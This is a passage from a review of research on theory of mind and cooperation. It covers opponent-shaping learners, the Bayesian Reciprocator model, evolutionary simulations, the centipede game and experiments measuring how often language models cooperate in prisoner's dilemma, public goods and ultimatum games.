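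A PPI agent is at level 3 on the scale because it explicitly predicts its partner's moves and acts on those predictions. An A2C agent is at least at level 2 because it responds to a record of its partner's past moves, but its behaviour doesn't show whether its network also predicts future ones. Neither agent sees its partner's rewards, and the results can be explained without assuming that either represents what its partner wants or believes.

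Some learning agents do not need even this much inference. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners learned win-stay, lose-shift while remembering only one round, although gifts were worth more in those simulations. Inference from a longer history is one way for agents to stop mutual keeping, and varied partners give them a reason to develop it.

The same inference also makes an agent vulnerable. The frozen agent in the second step adapted well to fixed strategies, and its partner exploited this ability. A new A2C agent averaged about 1.25 per round against a frozen A2C agent, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual giving. An agent that only adapts to its partner can end up cooperating on poor terms. Cooperation became fair when both agents could apply pressure on each other.

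### Beyond one small game

Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with small networks and fixed strategies that remember one round. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and in theory players who know which round is last should defect from the start. The researchers chose this length because their small networks would treat the game as endless, but more capable agents might learn to exploit the last rounds.

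Some shaping methods already work in larger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two agents and situations where each agent sees only part of what is happening. An agent using it favours actions that benefit another agent if recent events have gone better for itself than expected, and disfavours them if events have gone worse. This resembles reciprocity, but the agent has to estimate how much each action would benefit the others.

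In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover the learning rule itself. Once trained, their rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience, which includes the partner's moves. In tournaments covering five games, it had the highest average score, ahead of methods that could observe their partners' strategies or parameters.

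However, the researchers supplied some of what the rule needs. After each match, the agent receives an estimate of how often its partner cooperated in each situation, which is a level 2 record. When copies of the agent met in training, each received the average of both payoffs as its reward, so their cooperation with each other did not come from self-interest alone.

A more elaborate approach is to shape what a partner believes. The agents in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) have a built-in model of their partner's beliefs and choose actions partly to influence those beliefs. This improved behaviour in some controlled games with mixed motives. In richer games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated the value of its situation and on how strongly the shaping term influenced its learning.

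## Reasoning about a partner's motives and beliefs

Agents that shape or extort a partner need to know how it will respond, but not why. In the give-or-keep game, a partner may refuse because it is selfish, because it made a mistake, or because it is retaliating for an earlier refusal. Tit-for-tat responds to all three in the same way, and generous tit-for-tat forgives at random. A player that could infer the cause could forgive more selectively. It would need level 4 to work out what its partner wants. It would need level 5 to recognise retaliation, because retaliation depends on what the partner believes about the player.

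### Caring about players of the same kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that makes these inferences, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff, *R*₁, plus its partner's payoff, *R*₂, weighted by how strongly it believes that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If *B* is this belief, expressed as a probability, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

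*U* = *R*₁ + *B* × *R*₂.

The paper's own example is the give-or-keep game. A gift changes *U* by 3*B* − 1, so the agent gives if *B* is above 1/3. Learning agents with a fixed concern for others have the same threshold, but they keep giving to a selfish partner. The Bayesian Reciprocator stops because its concern shrinks as it becomes convinced that the partner is selfish.

The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each type of player the partner might be, it multiplies its previous belief by the probability that this type would have acted as the partner did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that the partner is of its own type. In the simplest case, it divides the rest equally between a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values both payoffs equally.

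If players make mistakes 2.5 per cent of the time, the formula gives each type a probability of 0.975 of doing what it prefers and 0.0125 of doing the opposite. Only the ratio of these numbers, 78 to 1, affects the result. The table shows what a Bayesian Reciprocator called Bob would believe about a partner called Alice if they took turns to decide.

| What Alice has done | Same kind as Bob | Selfish | Altruistic |
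|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Given on the first move | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Kept on the first move | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Kept after Bob kept on the first move | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Given after Bob kept on the first move | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

One unprovoked refusal by Alice is enough to make Bob stop giving. If Bob refused first, however, her refusal slightly improves his opinion of her, since one of his own kind would have done the same. Less attractively, the last row shows that once Bob is convinced Alice would give to anyone, he no longer regards her as one of his own kind and keeps instead of giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept this and call the agent a parochial cooperator. Indiscriminate givers also fare badly under stern judging, the reputation rule by which giving to cheats damages the giver's standing.

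### What beliefs about beliefs add

To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob has to work out what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Following this regress would soon take too much computation. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids the regress by computing what an outsider would believe after seeing only the events both players saw. It assumes each player knows the other would reach the same conclusion.

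This assumption lets two Bayesian Reciprocators recover from a mistake. In the next table, Alice means to give on the first move but keeps.

| Move | Bob's belief that Alice is of his kind | Alice's belief that Bob is of her kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice keeps by mistake | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2. Bob keeps | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 3. Alice gives | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 4. Bob gives | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Alice gives on the third move because she understands that Bob had a reason to refuse. If she couldn't represent his opinion of her, she would take him for a selfish player, and neither would give from then on. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would also stop giving, since each would copy the other's refusal.

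But a simpler rule can produce the same four moves. Under the standing rule for reputations, Alice loses her good standing on the first move, Bob keeps his because his refusal is justified, and Alice regains hers by giving. Players who follow this rule need only a label for each player, which is level 2. Recovering from a mistake therefore does not by itself show theory of mind.

Graded beliefs add to the labels by letting Bob weigh a refusal against Alice's earlier moves and the error rate. If Alice gives on her first move and refuses on her second, Bob's belief falls only to 0.50, so he keeps giving. After a long run of gifts, a single refusal barely changes his belief. If players made mistakes 30 per cent of the time, an unprovoked refusal on the first move would lower his belief to 0.26 instead of 0.02.

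This leniency can be exploited if Bob considers too few types of player. Suppose Alice alternates between giving and keeping. Each gift offsets the refusal that follows it, so Bob's belief moves between 0.66 and 0.50 and he gives every time. If both players choose at once in each round, Alice averages 2.5 and Bob 0.5. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Bayesian Reciprocator without behaving like one. But that depends on whether the agent has considered the right alternatives, and in their simulations its initial beliefs covered every type of player in the competition.

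### How the Bayesian Reciprocator fared in simulations

Most models of cooperation repeat one game, but people rarely face the same choice twice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates a new game for every encounter. One player can choose a gift from a list or do nothing. The gifts vary in how much the giver loses and how much one other player gains. No action is labelled as cooperative, so tit-for-tat can't be used here, because it has no rule for deciding which action would count as copying the partner.

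The researchers placed Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists in populations of ten, where types that earned more were more likely to spread. Selfish players were the most common type in the long run when each pair played fewer than three rounds, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more. In games of nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators remained the most common as long as players made mistakes less than 30 per cent of the time.

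Bayesian Reciprocators also sustained cooperation when no pair of players met twice but everyone saw every action, even if more than 20 per cent of actions were mistakes. They were much more sensitive to errors of perception, and selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions. Each observer assumes that the others saw what it saw, so when it misperceives an action, it also misjudges what they believe. Reputation rules fail for a similar reason when opinions are private.

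To compare the agent with simple rules, the researchers returned to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was absent, the most successful cooperative rule was win-stay, lose-shift if players moved simultaneously, and Forgiver if they took turns. Forgiver keeps only after it gave and its partner refused to give. Both rules sustained cooperation when errors were rare and games were long, but broke down once the error rate exceeded 10 per cent. The Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. It also made cooperation possible in shorter games and when gifts were worth less, and it remained the most common cooperative type when the researchers added every deterministic rule that depends only on the previous round.

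These results are the best support for the view that theory of mind widens the conditions under which cooperation holds. But the comparison favoured the Bayesian Reciprocator, which was given in advance the rules its opponents might be following, while the simple rules had no information about their opponents. It also was not penalised for its extra computation, which can be considerable. If different players see different events, it may have to track a separate set of beliefs for every possible group of observers, or about a thousand sets for ten players.

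### Motive and model

A selfish player with the same beliefs as the Bayesian Reciprocator would never choose to give in the give-or-keep game. It values only *R*₁, which a gift reduces by 1, and like the Bayesian Reciprocator it considers only the current decision. A selfish player that looked further ahead might give to preserve its partner's good opinion, but it would stop once that opinion no longer benefited it.

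In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) report the same limitation in agents that learn about their partners over many rounds. The agents differ in their order of theory of mind. An agent at order 0 only estimates how often its partner makes each choice, while agents at order 2 or above must also estimate their partner's order. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, agents at every order choose selfishly. Devaine and colleagues conclude that theory of mind alone can't explain why people are altruistic.

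The Bayesian Reciprocator cooperates because it models its partner and is motivated to help some partners. Altruists are also motivated to help, but they don't model their partners, so selfish players exploit them. Selfish players don't help anyone, however much they know about their partners. Modelling protects the Reciprocator from exploitation, so its strategy can spread even though selection depends only on a player's own payoff. Simple reciprocal rules also protect cooperators, but less reliably when mistakes are common.

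### When the game keeps changing

A player can use a model of what its partner wants in situations the two have never faced before. Suppose a gift in one round of the give-or-keep game takes 1 from the giver and brings the recipient 3, and in the next round it takes 3 and brings 1. A tit-for-tat player that received a gift in the first round would return one in the second and leave the pair worse off by 2. The Bayesian Reciprocator compares the payoffs each time and gives if its belief *B* times the recipient's gain exceeds the giver's loss. When *B* is 0.5, a gift must be worth more than twice what the giver loses.

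Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, tested whether players that infer what others want have an advantage when games change. Each pair in their tournament played 100 rounds, with each player choosing between two actions whose payoffs changed every round. One competitor was tit-for-tat, which copied the label of the partner's last action. Two other kinds of player each came in selfish, generous and spiteful versions. One kind chose by the payoffs and assumed that the partner would act at random. The other, which had theory of mind, used the partner's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave to others' payoffs, then predicted its next move.

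The researchers varied the games in three steps and simulated an evolutionary contest at each:

- When every game was a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, tit-for-tat took over the population.
- When the games could be of any type but were symmetrical between the players, tit-for-tat soon died out. About 70 per cent of the final population were selfish players without theory of mind, and about 30 per cent were selfish players with it.
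- When the games no longer had to be symmetrical, tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random, and selfish players with theory of mind took over.

Theory of mind therefore became more useful as the games became more varied. But the winner was selfish, and the generous player that could infer motives equally well died out. Unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, this generous player gave every partner's payoff the same weight, even if it had identified the partner as selfish. The simulations show that modelling a partner can be an advantage in changing situations, but not that it leads to cooperation. They also began with equal numbers of each type, and in the first contest tit-for-tat's success depended on which other players were present.

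### How much depth cooperation rewards

Devaine and colleagues found that more theory of mind was better in competition but not in coordination. They had agents with theory of mind of orders 0 to 4 play two games repeatedly. In hide and seek, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In battle of the sexes, both players do best if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Neither game is a social dilemma, since a player that knows what its partner will do has no temptation to cheat.

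In hide and seek, agents beat opponents of lower orders, and the highest order eventually took over the population. In battle of the sexes, order 0 died out and the population instead settled into a stable mixture of orders 1 and 2. Order 1 agents earned most when their partner reasoned more deeply than they did, and agents gained nothing by going beyond order 2.

Two agents at order 0, or two at order 1, failed to coordinate, much like the language-model agents whose orders matched. But two agents at order 2 succeeded. Each could estimate its partner's order, and one estimated order 0 while the other estimated order 1. Both were wrong, but because their estimates differed, one led and the other adapted. As with the learning agents that mistake each other for naive learners, an inaccurate model of the partner can be good enough for cooperation.

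In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) studied the centipede game, in which deeper reasoning can directly reduce what the players earn. Two players take turns to decide whether to take 80 per cent of a pot of money, which ends the game, or let the pot double. If neither takes the money, the first player gets 80 per cent of the final pot.

| When the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
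|---|---|---|
| First player takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second player takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First player takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second player takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4 the second player gets 3.20 by taking and 1.60 by waiting, so it should take. The first player should therefore take at step 3, the second at step 2, and the first at step 1, although both would earn far more by waiting. People seldom play this way, and most experimental games end between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

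In the model, each player inherits a number of reasoning steps and a belief about when others will take the pot. For example, a player with two reasoning steps might start by assuming that a player who doesn't reason takes the pot at step 3 of the game. A partner with one reasoning step would then take it at step 2, so the player takes it at step 1. Players can also misjudge each reasoning step, ending up one game step too early or too late.

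When such errors were rare, the population settled on taking the pot at once. When players erred in more than about 12 per cent of reasoning steps, selection favoured players that start from the belief that nobody will take the pot, reason three steps from there, and take it about halfway through the game. An error rate of about 19 per cent best matched human play, and at that rate players most commonly reasoned two steps. Most players that reasoned expected others to wait longer than they themselves did.

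The players earned more by waiting, but they waited because they combined optimism with unreliable reasoning. The result also depends on the reasoning procedure. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three and concentrated on the one that best fitted the human data. With the other two, players that reasoned for no steps or only one did best. In a version where the pot doesn't grow, most players took it early and did not reason about others.

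### When both players know the last round

Cooperation can break down in the same way in a repeated give-or-keep game with a known end. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of game to show that reasoning about others' beliefs can undermine cooperation as well as support it.

Suppose two selfish players know that they will play three rounds of a game in which each chooses to give or keep. In round 3 each keeps, whatever it believes about the other. To decide that giving in round 2 is pointless, a player must realise that its partner will keep in round 3, which means knowing that the partner also knows when the game ends. To reach the same conclusion about round 1, it must also know that its partner expects it to keep in round 3. Each additional round requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows. If the players have as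 many layers as there are rounds, they keep from the start. With fewer, they can't extend the reasoning back to round 1, and may cooperate until near the end.

According to Dafoe and colleagues, people can manage at least seven levels of such reasoning in experiments, so a lack of ability may not be the main reason they cooperate in games with a known end. They may also be unsure of their partner's motives. Suppose there are two rounds, and the partner either plays tit-for-tat, with probability *p*, or always keeps. A selfish player that gives in round 1 loses 1 but gains a chance *p* of receiving 3 in round 2, so it should give if *p* is above 1/3. The unravelling therefore depends on each player being sure that the other is selfish, as well as on how deeply they reason.

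### Language models that reason before they choose

Dafoe and colleagues also mention evidence that people contribute more to a group when they have to decide quickly. Some researchers take this to mean that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though others dispute it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models show the same pattern.

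Researchers tested GPT-4o in a public goods game for four players. Each player keeps some points or contributes them to a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally. A player gets back only half of what it contributes, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of single-round games when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when the researchers made it work through 15 intermediate steps first.

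Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, running 100 trials of each game. The table shows how often the models cooperated in a single round.

| Models (ordinary, then reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
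| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and the GPT-4o agents gradually reduced their contributions.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. Ordinary models contributed on average about 14 to 19 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed about 5 to 13, and in groups of o1-mini agents, 69 per cent were free riders that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

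However, more reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. The reasoning model o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Groups at the highest setting varied widely and earned the least, partly because their members punished each other more.

Neither study shows that modelling a partner makes language models less cooperative, because both varied reasoning in general. In a single-round dilemma, a player can work out, without predicting anything about its partner, that it ends up with more by keeping than by giving. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could track a particular partner's behaviour. The reasoning models may simply have been better at finding the choice with the higher payoff. The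 gossip experiments support this explanation, since reasoning models that never gave without gossip gave in most rounds when a good reputation brought future gifts.

### Results from 2026

Later experiments with more models weaken the evidence for a link between reasoning and selfishness. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The models were fairly similar in strategic depth, which Affonso measured with games that reward predicting what others will do. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

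Which company made a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5 per cent with it, a far smaller difference than in the previous generation. Cooperation also changed unpredictably between generations, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. The results may therefore not carry over to newer systems. Models with similar strategic skill can evidently differ widely in how much they cooperate, perhaps because their makers trained them differently.

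Affonso also examined repeated games in which the models knew that round 10 was the last. Three patterns stood out:

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10.
- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so about 56 per cent of the time in round 10.

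The sudden change in Gemini 3 Pro doesn't require a model of the partner, because a selfish player should keep in the last round whatever its partner does. A player that reasoned one step further would expect its partner to defect in round 10 and would stop cooperating in round 9. Gemini 3 Pro didn't, perhaps because it did not reason that far, or because it judged that cooperation was still worthwhile with a partner whose motives were uncertain. The Claude models' choices in round 10 could reflect a preference for cooperating, as Affonso suggests, or a failure to apply the logic of the last round, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

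*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see, which bears more directly on partner modelling. It reports that the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B earned 1.43 in a public goods game when it saw one past round, but 1.04 when it saw 80. With reasoning switched on, its reward fell from 1.36 to 1.02. A longer record of others' conduct thus made cooperation worse for this model, whether or not it reasoned first. Gemma-3-12B, however, earned the same in a prisoner's dilemma whether it saw one round or 80.

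Language models also don't respond to their partners quite as people do. In public goods games, people typically contribute less as the rounds go on, partly because they match what others give and become discouraged by free riders. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared this decline with the behaviour of eleven language models. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. A simple program that matched others' contributions reproduced the human decline, going from 48 to 7 per cent of what it could give. High contributions from a language model may therefore have little to do with how it models its partners.

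### Changing motives and partner models separately

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, varied a language model's motives and its reasoning about its partner independently. Their agents played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they could try again, for up to five rounds, but if they never agreed, neither got anything.

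The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also told it either to answer directly, to think step by step, or to reason about beliefs, desires and intentions (its own, its partner's or both). Six models played a total of 2,700 games. The main measure was how far the agents' offers and decisions departed from what the researchers expected of people with the same motives, such as an equal split between fair players.

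Proposals came closest to these expectations when agents thought about their partner, but agents that answered directly did almost as well. Agents told to think step by step did worst. When the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between games, most of the differences between reasoning methods were no longer reliable.

The agents mostly behaved as their assigned motives would suggest. Two fair agents reached agreement in every game, usually on an equal split at the first offer, while other combinations generally took longer. Even two greedy agents agreed in about 94 per cent of games, since each would otherwise have got nothing. Greedy proposers got 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, less than the 70 per cent or more that Yadav and colleagues expected of greedy people. They suspect that training to please human users had made the models less willing to act selfishly,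 though they did not test versions without this training.
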